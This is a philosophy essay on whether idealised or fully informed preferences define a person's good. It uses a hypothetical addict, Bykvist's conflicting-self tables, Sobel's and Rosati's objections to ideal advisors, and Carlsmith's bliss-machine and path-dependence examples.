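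Nora, an invented woman, has never used a certain highly addictive drug and has no wish to. At 30 she tries it at a party, and within a year she craves it every day and hates the craving. By 40 she has been off the drug for five years and rarely thinks about it. Flanagan, in *What is it like to be an addict*, describes a similar conflict from his own life. He sincerely told himself, his loved ones and mental health professionals that he wanted not to use, and then used again and again. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, contrast theorists who think a brain disease takes away an addict's control with others who think addicts make normal choices. Either view could be true of Nora, because the question here is what is good for her, not whether she can resist.

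### Five verdicts on a craving

Before Nora has tried the drug, the main accounts all imply that she shouldn't take it, at least if learning about the drug doesn't change her. She wants her friends, her job and a clear head, and she would lose all three by taking it. She may be curious, but Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, which exposes desires to repeated, vivid reminders of the facts, would probably remove that curiosity. The accounts start to differ once she craves the drug.

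Brandt's test works best on desires that rest on a false belief. If Nora smoked because she thought it made her look sophisticated, enough evidence to the contrary might end her desire to smoke. But her craving need not rest on any belief. Loeb summarises the test as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic", and if the drug has changed her brain directly, there may be nothing for facts and logic to correct. The craving then passes the test, and so does her wish to be rid of it. Brandt calls an action rational if a person with the surviving desires would perform it when fully informed. So if the craving is stronger, he has to say it is rational for Nora to take the drug. For some people, thinking vividly about next year would probably make the wish to be rid of the craving stronger than the craving itself, but Brandt's account gives him no other reason to favour that wish.

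Harry Frankfurt's work suggests a way to take her side. In 1971 he distinguished desires for things from desires about one's own desires. He used the term *second-order volition* for a person's wish for a particular desire to move her to act. His unwilling addict wants the drug but wants to act on her desire to abstain. His willing addict is delighted with her addiction and, according to *Frankfurt's Theory*, a set of university notes, would do whatever was necessary to regain the desire if it faded. Frankfurt also described a *wanton*, who may both want and not want the drug but, according to notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, has no preference about which desire she acts on.

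Frankfurt meant these cases to test theories of moral responsibility. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, explains that both addicts lack control over what they do, but differ in whether their actions express who they are. One could naturally go further and say that a person's endorsement also determines what is good for her. On that view, abstaining is good for Nora, who is unwilling, and the drug would be good for a willing addict. The wanton's desires do not settle whether the drug would be good. Matthews quotes a drug user who comes close to Frankfurt's willing addict. The user loved using and would have carried on if he could have done it "successfully", but he disliked what came with it.

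David Lewis built a theory of value on the same structure. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 2009, a reprint of a 1989 paper) holds that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis took valuing something to be *desiring to desire* it, and he thought conditions were ideal when a person had imagined the thing as fully as possible. His example was an addict who desires his euphoria but wishes he didn't, and who would like to desire an ordinary state of mind. Lewis concluded that this man does not value the euphoria. Neither does Nora, provided that fuller imagination would not change her second-order desires.

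Sobel notes Michael Smith's objection that someone who derives reasons from desires has no grounds for favouring a second-order desire over a stronger desire. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the woman who wants her co-worker to suffer and wishes she did not, since both are just desires. Some second-order desires also deserve little trust. A gay man whose family taught him to be ashamed may desire not to desire men, and most people would not conclude that men are bad for him. Lewis could reply that this man would lose the second-order desire if he fully imagined living without shame. That is plausible for many such men, but the reply relies on fuller imagination, so the appeal to second-order desires adds little.

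Railton's ideal advisor, who knows everything about Nora and wants things on her behalf, can give more practical advice. While Nora is 31 and dependent on the drug, the advisor would know how severe abrupt withdrawal would be, and might want Nora to want a substitute drug and a gradual reduction in dose. When Nora is 40, the advisor might want her to avoid old friends who still use. The advisor's aims could stay the same while her advice changed with Nora's condition, as we would expect of a good doctor.

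It matters, though, whether the advisor shares the craving. Railton gives her more knowledge and greater powers of imagination, but neither would necessarily weaken the craving. If the fully informed Nora of 31 still craves the drug, she might want Nora to have it. She would at least be conflicted, as Nora is.

Smith published his own version in the same symposium as Lewis, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989). He argued that someone who judges an act desirable either has some motivation to do it or is irrational. He was answering Michael Stocker's observation that tiredness, illness or despair can leave a person able to see what is good but without the will to pursue it. By Smith's standard, Nora is irrational on days when she is in that state, but she meets the standard on other days because she has some motivation to abstain, and Smith does not require it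 to be the stronger one.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith went further, arguing that a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, and that such claims are true only if all fully rational people would agree about what to do in those circumstances. This allows for different tastes. A beer drinker can agree that a person who prefers wine has reason to go to the wine bar, because her preference is one of her circumstances. On this view, Nora at 30, 31 and 40 would have to agree, if fully rational, about what Nora at 31 should do. If they did, they could consider the craving as a fact about her, but its strength alone could not settle their decision.

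Smith's demand for agreement makes his verdict on Nora very secure if rational people do converge. If they don't, the theory implies that she has no reason either to take the drug or to leave it alone, a possibility that he accepts in principle, since a dispositional theory can turn out to show that all our claims about value are false. (Whether a person's idealised selves would in fact agree is a separate problem.)

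Five years after she stops taking the drug, Nora is much easier to advise. She no longer has a daily craving, she is glad it has gone, and her informed advisor would want her to stay away from the drug. The craving looks like an interruption because the thought experiment stipulates that her values at 30 and at 40 match. If she had grown to love the addiction instead, her later values would have supported taking the drug.

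### An explanation that needs no outside standard

The best argument for idealised-preference accounts is that they can explain why Nora's craving does not make the drug good for her using only her own attitudes, without claiming that sobriety is objectively valuable. If she had been pleased with her addiction, most of these theorists would allow that the drug might be good for her. A theorist who puts sobriety on an objective list has to say that the willing and unwilling addicts are making the same mistake. A hedonist can distinguish them only if one enjoys her life more.

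Critics such as Enoch suspect that philosophers idealise people's desires in order to get answers they already believe for other reasons. Sobel replies that anyone who wanted a particular answer would be unlikely to choose full information as the ideal, because it is hard to tell what a fully informed person would want. This is a good reply in general, but Nora's case may be an exception, since most of us feel sure that an informed person would refuse the drug.

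Lewis had a different defence, which Sobel also discusses. When people are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully, and they trust their desires most in matters of taste, where they already know what the options are like. On Lewis's defence, idealisation only extends this habit. Enoch answers that the habit supports his side, because ordinary people think they are discovering values that exist independently of them. But he concedes that his objection is much weaker against someone who, like Lewis, openly proposes to revise the ordinary idea of value.

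Imagining an option more fully, or trying it, is a sensible way to choose a job, a house or an ice cream, but doing so with an addictive drug may change the person who is deciding.

### The exposure problem

At 30, Nora can read every scientific paper on the drug and interview a thousand users and still not know what it is like to take it. If an idealisation procedure leaves this out, her advisor lacks information about the main reason people take the drug. If the procedure includes it, the advisor has to undergo an experience that may change what she wants. A theorist therefore seems to have to choose between an advisor who doesn't know enough and one who may favour the drug because of its effect on her.

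L. A. Paul describes choices of this kind in *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience is *epistemically* transformative if it teaches you something you could not have learned without having it, such as what durian tastes like. It is *personally* transformative if it changes your core preferences or your sense of who you are. Becoming a parent may do both. Paul imagines that friends who have become vampires invite you to join them. They all say that being a vampire is wonderful and that no human could understand it. She argues that you cannot make this choice in the usual way, by imagining each future and asking which you would prefer, because you cannot imagine being a vampire and don't know what you would care about if you were one. She suggests asking instead whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become.

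That may be a good reason to have a child, but it sounds like a terrible reason to take heroin. Richard Pettigrew replied to Paul that someone can treat her ignorance about a new experience like any other uncertainty. If 80 of every 100 people like Nora who tried the drug wish they hadn't, she has good evidence about how she would feel, even though she can't imagine the high. This seems right, and it deals with most real addictive drugs. It helps less with the vampires, because their enthusiasm may result from the change she is trying to evaluate.

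Carlsmith describes a bliss machine, an example he credits to Carl Shulman. People who spend time in the machine routinely come to regard that time as the highest good, because it sends such strong reward signals to their brains. These are the same kind of signals that people get from travel, good food or romantic love. You currently care more about things other than pleasure, but you learn that you would change your mind if you tried the machine. Carlsmith asks whether your idealisation procedure involves trying it, and whether doing so would distort your values or show you how good the experience really is.

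Carlsmith's bliss machine tests which version of a person should judge, unlike Nozick's experience machine, which tests what people value. The bliss machine is also a harder case than Nora's, because it lacks all the features that separate Nora from her craving. Its users have no regrets and, in Lewis's terms, desire to desire the machine. Considering the facts vividly would not change their minds, since they already know the facts better than anyone, and an advisor who had used the machine would recommend it.

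The advisor would also approve of how she became an advisor, but Carlsmith thinks this proves very little. Someone who has been made to love the machine will be glad she went through the procedure that did it, just as someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would be glad of the brainwashing.

His other example, which doesn't involve pleasure, is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists. It contains no falsehoods or logical errors, and you, an altruist, learn that it would convert you too. You might consider it brainwashing, but after reading it you would think it had shown you a more compelling way to live. A theorist who says that full information includes the contents of all novels has already favoured your later judgment over your present one.

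### Keeping the judge unchanged

One possible solution is for the advisor to know all about the machine, including exactly how much she would love it, without ever having used it. Brandt had a similar rule, which excluded from cognitive psychotherapy the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. Under this rule, Nora's advisor could not take the drug while forming her view. But the drug offers exactly this kind of artificially induced feeling, so the rule excludes what she needs to evaluate.

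The rule would also be too strict in other cases, such as that of Sobel's person who has never eaten pineapple and needs to taste it. A defender could reply that tasting pineapple only reveals a liking the person was already disposed to have, while the machine creates a new one. That difference is real, and she could base her rule on it without first deciding what is good. But plenty of good experiences also create new likings. A man may be bored by opera until his tenth performance, and few new parents were already disposed to love that particular child. To allow these changes but exclude the machine, the defender has to say which new likings improve a person's view of her life, and she had hoped to learn that from the advisor.

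Another proposal is to consult someone who has had the experience and has since calmed down. Nora at 40 fits well because she remembers the high and no longer craves it. But her memory may be a poor guide to how the high felt, just as the buprenorphine patients may have undervalued relief once their craving had passed. People who remember a high are also not always calm about it. In The Daily Beast's *There's a reason that addicts say yes to drugs*, a former heroin user with a house, a cat and good friends describes watching old footage of himself smoking heroin in a run-down flat. He expected to feel grateful for how his life had changed, but he envied his past self.

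Even if the advisor remembered perfectly, the theorist would still have to explain why calm deserves more trust than excitement. Calm may help Nora work out whether she can afford the drug, but it does not obviously help her judge how much an hour of ecstasy is worth. People in love may see something about a marriage that they cannot see when they are detached. Nobody recovers from the bliss machine on her own, so to produce a calm former user, someone has to pull her out against her will and wait for her values to change again. The theorist would have to justify that second change as much as the first.

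### Screening out illegitimate influences

The drug seems suspicious partly because it could have made Nora love anything. The laser that drew some rats to a shock rod drew others to sugar or cocaine. Carlsmith, again crediting a discussion with Shulman, considers a rule that it counts against a process's legitimacy if the process would have persuaded a person whatever its message was. This rule would count against a gifted orator who can convince his audience of anything, and against a pattern of pixels that reprogrammed whoever saw it.

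The rule excludes some of the worst cases, and we can apply it without deciding whether the message was true or the object good. But it excludes too much, because, as Carlsmith points out, people become attached to their home town and their family in much the same way. Someone who grew up in Leeds would have loved Hull if her parents had lived there, yet nobody thinks this makes her affection for Leeds a distortion.

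The rule also excludes too little. The novel converts people because of what it says. If a second novel, equally free of errors, turned egoists into altruists, many people who would call the first book brainwashing would give the second to their children. They may be right, but they are distinguishing the books by the values readers end up with. Someone who believed that values exist independently of us could say that only the second book leads to the truth. On Carlsmith's definition, there is no such truth until the theorist has decided which books the idealised person reads.

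### A veto for the earlier self

Sidgwick's formula suggests that the person as she is now should decide. Nora at 30 would learn exactly how the drug or the machine would change her, and could then refuse to count the opinion of anyone it had changed in ways she rejects. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) gives this idea some support. Some of our wants are conditional on their own persistence. A bachelor may want to be married only if he would still want it once he was. Ideals lack this condition. Bykvist now wants to be honest and healthy in the future, even if by then he has become dishonest and lazy. If Nora values a clear head in the same way, her wish covers the future in which she loves the machine, and she is not mistaken to keep that wish even though she knows she would later give it up.

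Stopping at this veto seems wrong to me for people whose present ideals are bad for them, which includes most of us at some age. A six-year-old who thinks kissing is disgusting would veto romance, and a man who grew up in a closed sect would veto every history book that might shake his faith. Carlsmith notes that some people would approve of a procedure that locked in their beliefs before they had learned much. The veto also puts a person's views about how to improve her values beyond criticism, though those views may be as muddled as the rest.

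A theorist could limit the veto to ideals that the person formed freely and with decent information, which would include Nora's and exclude the sect member's. But he would then have to say which upbringings distort a person's values, the same question that arose with the novel and the machine. The veto would also do little for someone who became addicted at 14, before she had any settled ideals for it to protect.

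### When the choice sets the standard

Perhaps it is a mistake to look for one privileged judge of what is good for a person. Bykvist considers a philosopher who must choose between a post in Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will prefer whichever life he takes up. He also considers someone who will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. We cannot simply follow the preferences she will have, because they depend on what she does. If the Oxford life is best for the philosopher only when he chooses it, he has to predict his choice before he can deliberate about it.

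Two principles seem natural for cases like these:

1. A life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it while living it.
2. If she would prefer one life to another whichever of the two she was living, the first is better for her.

Bykvist shows that they can contradict each other. The numbers below are his, applied here to a drug. A positive number means she favours a life, and a negative number means she is against it.

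| | Attitude to the sober life | Attitude to the drug life |
|---|---|---|
| If she lives soberly | 0 | −2 |
| If she takes the drug | 8 | 6 |

When sober, she finds the sober life neither good nor bad, and the drug life slightly worse. On the drug, she likes both lives but would still rather be sober. By the first principle, the drug life is good for her and the sober life is not, so the sober life can't be better. By the second principle, the sober life is better, because she prefers it whether or not she is on the drug.

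The second principle can also produce a cycle from three lives, although each of her possible selves has a perfectly consistent ranking:

| Life she leads | How she would then rank all three |
|---|---|
| A | C ≻ A ≻ B |
| B | A ≻ B ≻ C |
| C | B ≻ C ≻ A |

She would prefer A to B whether she were in A or in B, B to C whether she were in B or in C, and C to A whether she were in C or in A. If one situation is better for her than another whenever she would prefer it in both, then A is better for her than B, B than C, and C than A. So if this principle is true and a person's idealised selves differ, making each self coherent is not enough to make the person's good coherent.

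Giving every possible self full information would help when she wants something only on the condition that she would go on wanting it. The bachelor who learns that he would hate being married loses interest in it. But Bykvist doubts that information would make people agree when their attitudes express ideals, since what an informed person wants still depends on her character, and the choice may change her character drastically. A theorist could define the ideal selves as people who want only what is objectively desirable. They would then agree, but Bykvist points out that their desires would no longer help determine what is valuable.

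Bykvist's own solution is to drop the second principle. Each possible self judges only the life she leads. We then compare how much she would favour each life while living it, and the one she would favour more is better for her. In the first table we compare the 0 in the top left with the 6 in the bottom right, so the drug life is better for her. Bykvist accepts this sort of result even though she would prefer sobriety in either case. Any regret she felt on the drug would already have lowered her attitude to that life as a whole, and she would still favour it.

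That is reasonable for a fiddler who occasionally misses philosophy, but less convincing here, because the drug seems to make everything look good to Nora, including sobriety. The rule works much better for an unwilling addict. Bykvist assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life, so the example needs a Nora who never recovers and hates her life for as long as she is addicted. If she would have been happy with a sober life, that life is better for her, and we can know this without comparing the strength of the two selves' feelings.

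The bliss machine does require that comparison. Suppose Nora would favour her life outside the machine at 7 and her life inside it at 9. By this rule she should enter, even if the prospect horrifies her today. If she would favour life inside at only 6, she should stay out by the same rule, so an engineer could change the answer by turning up the reward. Bykvist could object that he counts only preferences that are rational, autonomous and authentic. The machine user's preferences are consistent and she is under no illusion about the facts, so he would have to exclude them as inauthentic, which would require first deciding that the machine had distorted her values.

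## Thought experiments about conflicting idealised selves

Bykvist's philosopher, who might become a folk fiddler, would prefer whichever life he took up. We could try to settle which life is better for him by asking an ideal advisor who knows both equally well. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this approach is unworkable, and crazy88's article sets out four of his objections.

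### Advisors of different ages

People's outlooks change as they get older, and Sobel thinks the outlooks of their idealised selves would change too. Suppose Maria, who is 40, has to decide whether to take a job abroad or stay near her parents. An idealised version of Maria at 25 advises her to go, while an idealised version of her at 60 advises her to stay. Both advisors know all the facts, including how the other feels. The objection holds only if information doesn't remove the differences of outlook that people start with.

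A theorist could let a person's idealised preferences at one age decide what is good for her, as Sidgwick did by choosing the present. That makes some sense for a woman who has to decide today, but any such choice is ad hoc according to crazy88's article. Choosing the present would also make the job good for Maria on Monday and bad for her on Tuesday if her outlook changed overnight.

The theorist could instead combine the two opinions, perhaps through a parliament of idealised selves who vote and trade. But he would need a common scale, because each advisor's points measure only her own preferences. If the younger advisor favours the job by 10 points and the older one favours staying by 4, the job seems to win. But we could just as well multiply the older advisor's points by three, and then staying would win by 12 to 10.

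The pseudonymous writer Gwern summarises Sobel's argument in *Against utilitarianism*, and one reader of that summary proposed a simpler answer. On this answer, two lives are incomparable for a person if her informed selves disagree about which to recommend. This is reasonable, but it has the same drawback as Bernheim and Rangel's rule for choices made in different states. Considering more informed selves can only remove rankings.

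### One judge for every life

Sobel's next two objections concern how an advisor could learn what each life is like. He assumes that a person can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias. In his example, an advisor who had experienced several of the first kisses someone might have could no longer experience another as a person who had never kissed anybody would.

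Living the lives one after another therefore won't work. Sobel thinks the best alternative is for the advisor to forget each life before she starts the next, and to recover all the memories at the end. His second objection is that suddenly remembering a life may be very different from having lived it. Suppose she lived one life as a village priest who never doubted his faith, and another as an atheist. She can remember that the priest had no doubts, but she now also has the atheist's doubts when she looks back on his life.

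The third objection is that the process might drive the advisor insane. Stipulating that she stays sane may not help, because perhaps anyone similar enough to Maria to set a standard for Maria's good would go mad, which would leave nobody to consult. Gwern replies that Sobel treats the advisor too much like a human being, and that a sufficiently powerful mind need not share our limits. That may well be true, but making her mind more powerful also makes it less like Maria's.

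Rosati doubts that a single advisor could appreciate every life. Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, explains the difficulty by comparing two choices. Someone who picks liquorice ice cream over peach keeps the tastes she had before. But someone choosing between living in close sympathy with other people and staying stubbornly insensitive to them is also choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Each life can be fully appreciated only by a certain sort of person, so an advisor who could appreciate both might have no personality of her own with which to prefer one. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an advisor is hard to imagine, but doesn't show that one is impossible.

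Gwern also describes a reply by Anton Tupa, who denies that the advisor must take up each life's viewpoint. Tupa thinks she could assess a life from facts about it, and he doubts that knowing what something is like adds much to an evaluation. This would avoid both the amnesia and the madness. His reply is less convincing for lives whose main attraction is an experience the advisor has never had, which is the exposure problem again.

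Some comparisons are easy. Another of Gwern's readers imagined that Alice spends a day reading a good book while angry baboons beat up Bob, and pointed out that he could tell whose day was better. Gwern replied with an analogy to Alan Turing's proof that no general method can determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. Anyone can see that a program consisting of the single instruction "halt" will stop, but that doesn't refute Turing. Similarly, Sobel's objections count against the idea of a judge who can rank all possible lives, even though Alice's and Bob's days are easy to compare. An account that requires only partial coherence is consistent with both points.

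Gwern thinks most of the argument fails if the advisor can make mistakes. That reply helps people who consult an advisor to find out what is good for someone, but it doesn't help on Carlsmith's definition, where the advisor's attitudes make something good for a person. On that definition, a theorist would have to appeal to a better judge to call one of the advisor's verdicts a mistake.

### Better off dead

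Sobel's fourth objection is that the advisor, used to near-perfection, may decide that her ordinary counterpart would be better off dead. We might think the same about ourselves if we imagined an accident that left us with severe mental damage. Death is sometimes better for a person, but the advisor might recommend it because an ordinary life looks so poor beside her own, however good that life is in itself.

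Suppose the three lives open to Maria are worth 70, 50 and 20 to her, and death is worth 0. An advisor who looks down on all human lives might mark each down by 80, to −10, −30 and −60. The advisor would still rank the three lives correctly, so Maria could safely take her advice about the job, but the advisor would also rank all three below death. A theorist could avoid this by using the advisor only to compare lives with one another, but would then have no answer for a patient in great pain who wants to know whether to go on living.

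The advisor may also misjudge more specific things. Murphy quotes Sobel's claim that the limitations idealisation removes are fundamental to how we come to value things. If Maria treasures a last summer with her father because there won't be another, an advisor with endless time and a perfect memory may know that she treasures it but be unable to feel why.

### Whether she has to listen

Rosati's other main objection is that even if the theorist solves all these problems and produces a sane, well-informed advisor with a definite opinion, the person might not care about that opinion. She argues that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. At the very least, learning that her informed self would want something for her should have some pull on her. But becoming informed may give the advisor concerns that the person doesn't share.

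Norlin's example is a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her idealised self, as advisor, must empathise with the friends to understand how this feels to them, and may then want her to keep quiet. The woman lacks that empathy, so the advice may not move her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that a chocolate-loving version of herself would order the chocolate pie.

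Rosati is not sure how much this objection proves. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reports that Rosati would allow the informed self some authority as long as its viewpoint addresses the concerns that made the person seek better information. If the woman wanted to know how to keep her friends, she has a reason to listen to her informed self. As Norlin says, it is an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their advisors wanted.

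Rosati also argues that full-information accounts identify a person with her present motives, and so can't properly address what kind of person she should be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. The woman may wish she were kinder, and an advisor who started from that wish could reasonably tell her to keep quiet. This is a good reply to Rosati for someone with such an ideal, but if the woman also prides herself on her frankness, the advisor has two ideals to reconcile.

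Loeb thinks full-information theories combine the intuition that a person's good must be able to motivate her with the intuition that desires improve as information increases. Each seems sensible, but they are in tension. Nobody could learn everything relevant in a human lifetime, so the fully informed advisor needs a very different mind, and Loeb doubts that such a being's motives would have any bearing on the person's good. Shemmer illustrates this kind of worry with an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. The informed self's wish to tackle a hard problem is weak evidence of what would be good for the labourer.

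Railton's formula was meant to handle such cases by asking what the mathematician would want the *labourer* to want. Shemmer objects that the mathematician needs some standard for adjusting his own desires to the labourer's situation. If he wanted a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for the labourer, we would suspect him of ill will rather than conclude that hard work is good for the labourer. Requiring him to be benevolent would make the formula circular, because to be benevolent is to promote someone's well-being, which the formula was meant to define.

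Norlin suggests a more modest standard, on which "full information" means everything the person herself is capable of knowing. This resembles the informed preferences Fumagalli defends, and it keeps the advisor recognisably human. According to Gwern's summary, Loeb objects that limiting information to the science of a person's own day would make her good depend implausibly on the date. Smoking, for instance, would have been good for people until doctors discovered the harm. Norlin's standard avoids that result, because a smoker in 1920 was capable of understanding the evidence even though nobody had collected it. The drawback is that a person's limits help determine what is good for her.

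### A mind the size of a galaxy

Carlsmith takes the idea of full information literally. A being that knew everything would need far more memory than a human brain has, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain as big as a galaxy, whom he calls galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe shows him his ideal world, in which light bounces in intricate patterns off tiny mirrored machines that compute things Carlsmith has no concepts for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no.

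Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, whose appeal he can see for himself. Galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that created galaxy Joe. He wants to know whether that process showed galaxy Joe something precious or turned him into an alien.

We already doubt the authority of such enlarged minds in other cases. Carlsmith imagines an owner deciding whether to put down a sick dog, and asks if the owner should consult a vastly more intelligent creature that used to be the dog. The creature would know everything about the dog's condition, but it seems odd to let the creature's tastes determine what the dog values. Someone might answer that a person, unlike a dog, has considered values to develop. That difference is relevant, but it doesn't show that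 a person's values are developed enough to survive such a change.

Shemmer's test might separate good advice from imposition. The person advised need not understand the reasons for the advice, but somebody she has good reason to trust must be able to. A patient who can't follow a medical paper can rely on her doctor in this way. Galaxy Joe's advice might not pass, because nobody with a mind the size of Carlsmith's could confirm it, and other galaxy-sized minds might have changed in the same way as galaxy Joe.

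Carlsmith puts more trust in a humbler advisor, a ghostly version of himself that has unlimited patience and can travel anywhere in space and time. He trusts the ghost more because it is not much cleverer than he is. If he lets it copy itself, redesign its mind and found a civilisation, his confidence in its values gradually fades, but there is no obvious point at which he should stop trusting it.

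### Two books in two orders

Even if each advisor deserved trust, the same person might have several, depending on the order in which she learned things. Ines, a hypothetical person, thinks half of her spare money should go to strangers in need and half to her family and friends. She is about to read two books. One argues that 90% should go to strangers, because distance makes no moral difference, and the other that 10% should, because special ties give life its meaning.

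If a book's figure is within 50 points of her own, Ines finds the book persuasive and moves her figure halfway towards the book's. If the gap is larger, she understands every argument but rejects the conclusion, because it relies on premises she no longer shares.

| Share she thinks should go to strangers | Reads the 90% book first | Reads the 10% book first |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% |
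| After one book | 70% | 30% |
| After both books | 70% | 30% |
| After reading both again | 80% | 20% |
| After many more readings | Close to 90% | Close to 10% |

After Ines reads one book, the other book's figure is 60 points from her view, so it no longer changes her mind. Both versions of Ines have read the same pages and made no factual mistake. Further reflection pushes their views apart, whatever order they reread the books in, and each settles on a stable view that depends on which book she read first (path dependence).

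A defender might say that Ines is closed-minded and that idealisation should correct this. Suppose she always moves halfway towards a book's figure, however distant it is. She then ends at 40% if she reads the 90% book first and at 60% if she reads it second, because the later book has more influence. If she keeps rereading them in turn, she swings between about 37% and 63% and never settles. A third rule is to average her starting view and the two books' figures, which gives 50% in either order. This removes the path dependence but gives a silly book as much weight as a wise one. Someone has to decide how much weight each book deserves, and the books give conflicting answers to that question too.

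Real people pick up values in equally accidental ways. Carlsmith describes someone who meets a woman who loves the Stoics, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. An idealised person would eventually read every other writer too, but if she is like Ines, Seneca would already have changed her by the time she read them.

Shemmer considers a man whose informed self converts to a religion and now wants the man to convert too. Converting is reasonable given the information, but not required. Shemmer proposes that in such cases the informed self can't justifiably want the man to do anything that would be unreasonable for him as he is. On this proposal, neither of Ines's later selves can override her, since neither could show her at the start that reason requires 90% or 10%. But she is left without advice on how to divide the money. Shemmer thinks this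 is the only coherent reading of Railton's view, and argues that it conflicts with ordinary ideas about well-being.

### Why improve the judge at all?

Path dependence would worry a realist less. If there were a correct share to give to strangers, independent of anyone's attitudes, at least one version of Ines would have got it wrong, and a realist could look for the fault in her reasoning. Realists can justify idealising the judge on the grounds that it makes her more accurate, but those who think attitudes constitute value need a different reason to idealise. Enoch's example of the watch, in "Why Idealize?" (2005), draws on this contrast.

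As Sobel explains, Enoch presents idealised-preference theorists with a dilemma. People adopt such theories to connect a person's good with what actually moves her, which gives them a natural reason to trust her actual desires. But actual desires give absurd results, as with the glass of bleach. Idealised desires give better results, but Enoch thinks theorists' only reason to prefer them is that they do, which is ad hoc because almost any theory could be patched up this way.

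Sobel answers, as with his ice-cream taster, that idealisation lets a person respond to the option as it really is. He also imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible. In a sense, she wants only the marriage she imagines, not the one she would have. If what matters is whether she wants a thing, it is natural to give more authority to desires that respond to the thing as it is. Sobel also denies that only actual desires connect a person with her good. Visitors to a town ask locals which restaurants are good without feeling that a recommendation threatens their own tastes. Enoch replies in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that the problem remains.

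Sobel gives a good reason to inform the judge, and it doesn't depend on getting a particular answer, but it supports only part of what theorists ask of idealisation. Both versions of Ines know exactly where the money would go and what it would do, so each one's desire is for the option as it really is. Sobel's reason gives no basis for choosing which of them to consult, or for deciding whether she should be calm, empathetic or consistent. It also depends on what he calls a "perfect forecast" of every option, and he acknowledges that an idealisation loses this support to the extent that it can't provide one. His own argument about first kisses was that no single advisor could have such a forecast for all the lives open to a person.

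### Three ways to choose a procedure

Carlsmith contrasts human beings with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" in a particular slot. We could make Clippy much more intelligent and then check the slot to confirm that its goal had not changed. People have no such slot, and we can't reject an idealisation procedure for changing their true values, because the procedure determines those values. So a theorist needs some other way to tell a good procedure from something like a blow to the head, and Carlsmith considers three.

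Full information is the best candidate for something that could settle a conflict between a person's values independently of her attitudes. A fully informed person need not put off a decision in case she later discovers a relevant fact. But if values are not facts about the world, even complete knowledge of the world doesn't determine which of two conflicting values she should give up. She might adjust her principles and intuitions until they fit together, a method philosophers call *reflective equilibrium*, but she would still have to decide how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition.

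Nick Beckstead suggested to Carlsmith that she could use whatever balance works in subjects that do have right answers, such as physics, but Carlsmith doesn't see why she should. Simplicity may be a good guide in physics because the truth there is often simple, but on this view there is no independent truth about value for it to guide her to.

The theorist could let Ines's actual attitudes decide how to weigh the books, since her good is in question. Yudkowsky's CEV partly works like this, because it asks what people would want if they were more like the people they wished they were. But Ines may be as unsure about how to reflect as she is about the money. Asking her to use her favourite method to choose a method is like asking a group that disagrees about voting rules to vote on them.

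If Ines does have a favourite method, giving her present attitudes to methods the final say makes that method immune to criticism. Suppose she trusts simple principles, and then learns that her method would lead her to stop caring more about her own children than about anyone else's. She might take that as a reason to distrust the method. People often revise their methods for such reasons, but this approach doesn't allow her to.

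*By her idealised attitudes.* It is circular to say that Ines should use the method she would choose if she were wiser, because we need a method of idealisation to find out what a wiser Ines would choose. A theorist can break the circle by accepting any method that the person it produces would approve of. This test excludes some methods, such as one that uses lies to produce a person who hates lying, but it is far too easy to pass. Users of the bliss machine would approve of the machine, and both versions of Ines pass too. The Ines who gives 90% to strangers is glad she read that book first, because otherwise strangers would have received much less, and the Ines who gives 10% is just as glad of the opposite order.

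Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. Carlsmith imagines defining a person's good as what ten copies of her would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies spending a thousand years checking each step. One could ask why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or another group to check the checkers. In practice, people stop reflecting when they run out of time, but a theorist can't justify a definition of value that way. Wherever the theorist ends the process, a longer one might have reached a different result.

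### Hoping that the selves agree

None of this would matter much if every reasonable idealisation procedure produced the same preferences. Perhaps the effect of reading order fades after enough books, and Maria's advisors at 25 and 60 would agree if they thought for long enough, but these are claims about human psychology and could be false.

The evidence is thin and mostly indirect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of trolley cases affected the judgments of philosophers with years of training, but they asked participants for only a minute or two of thought. Specialists in population ethics have thought for decades and still disagree, though they didn't all start with the same convictions. A month without Facebook only modestly changed how much people thought it was worth, which suggests that some preferences change little when people learn more. A direct test would randomly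 assign people to read the same long course of books in opposite orders, then follow them for years to see whether their views converged. The researchers could then tell each group what the other had concluded and see whether that changed anyone's mind.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that only a person with few firm values loses nothing by hoping that her idealised selves will converge. If they agree, she gains by following them, and if they don't, no answer was better than any other. But a father who is already sure that he should put his children first could lose something he cares about deeply by deferring to a procedure with an arbitrary result.

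A second defence is to accept some disagreement among the idealised selves. Carlsmith thinks that hardly any plausible version of himself would want to eat as many bricks as possible or fill the universe with helium, so those projects would be mistakes for him even if his idealised selves disagreed about much else. How much such selves would agree is again an empirical matter, but they would very likely agree to some degree. Whether that is enough depends on what the person wants to know. Both versions of Ines would tell her not to gamble the money away, but that doesn't answer her question about how to divide it.

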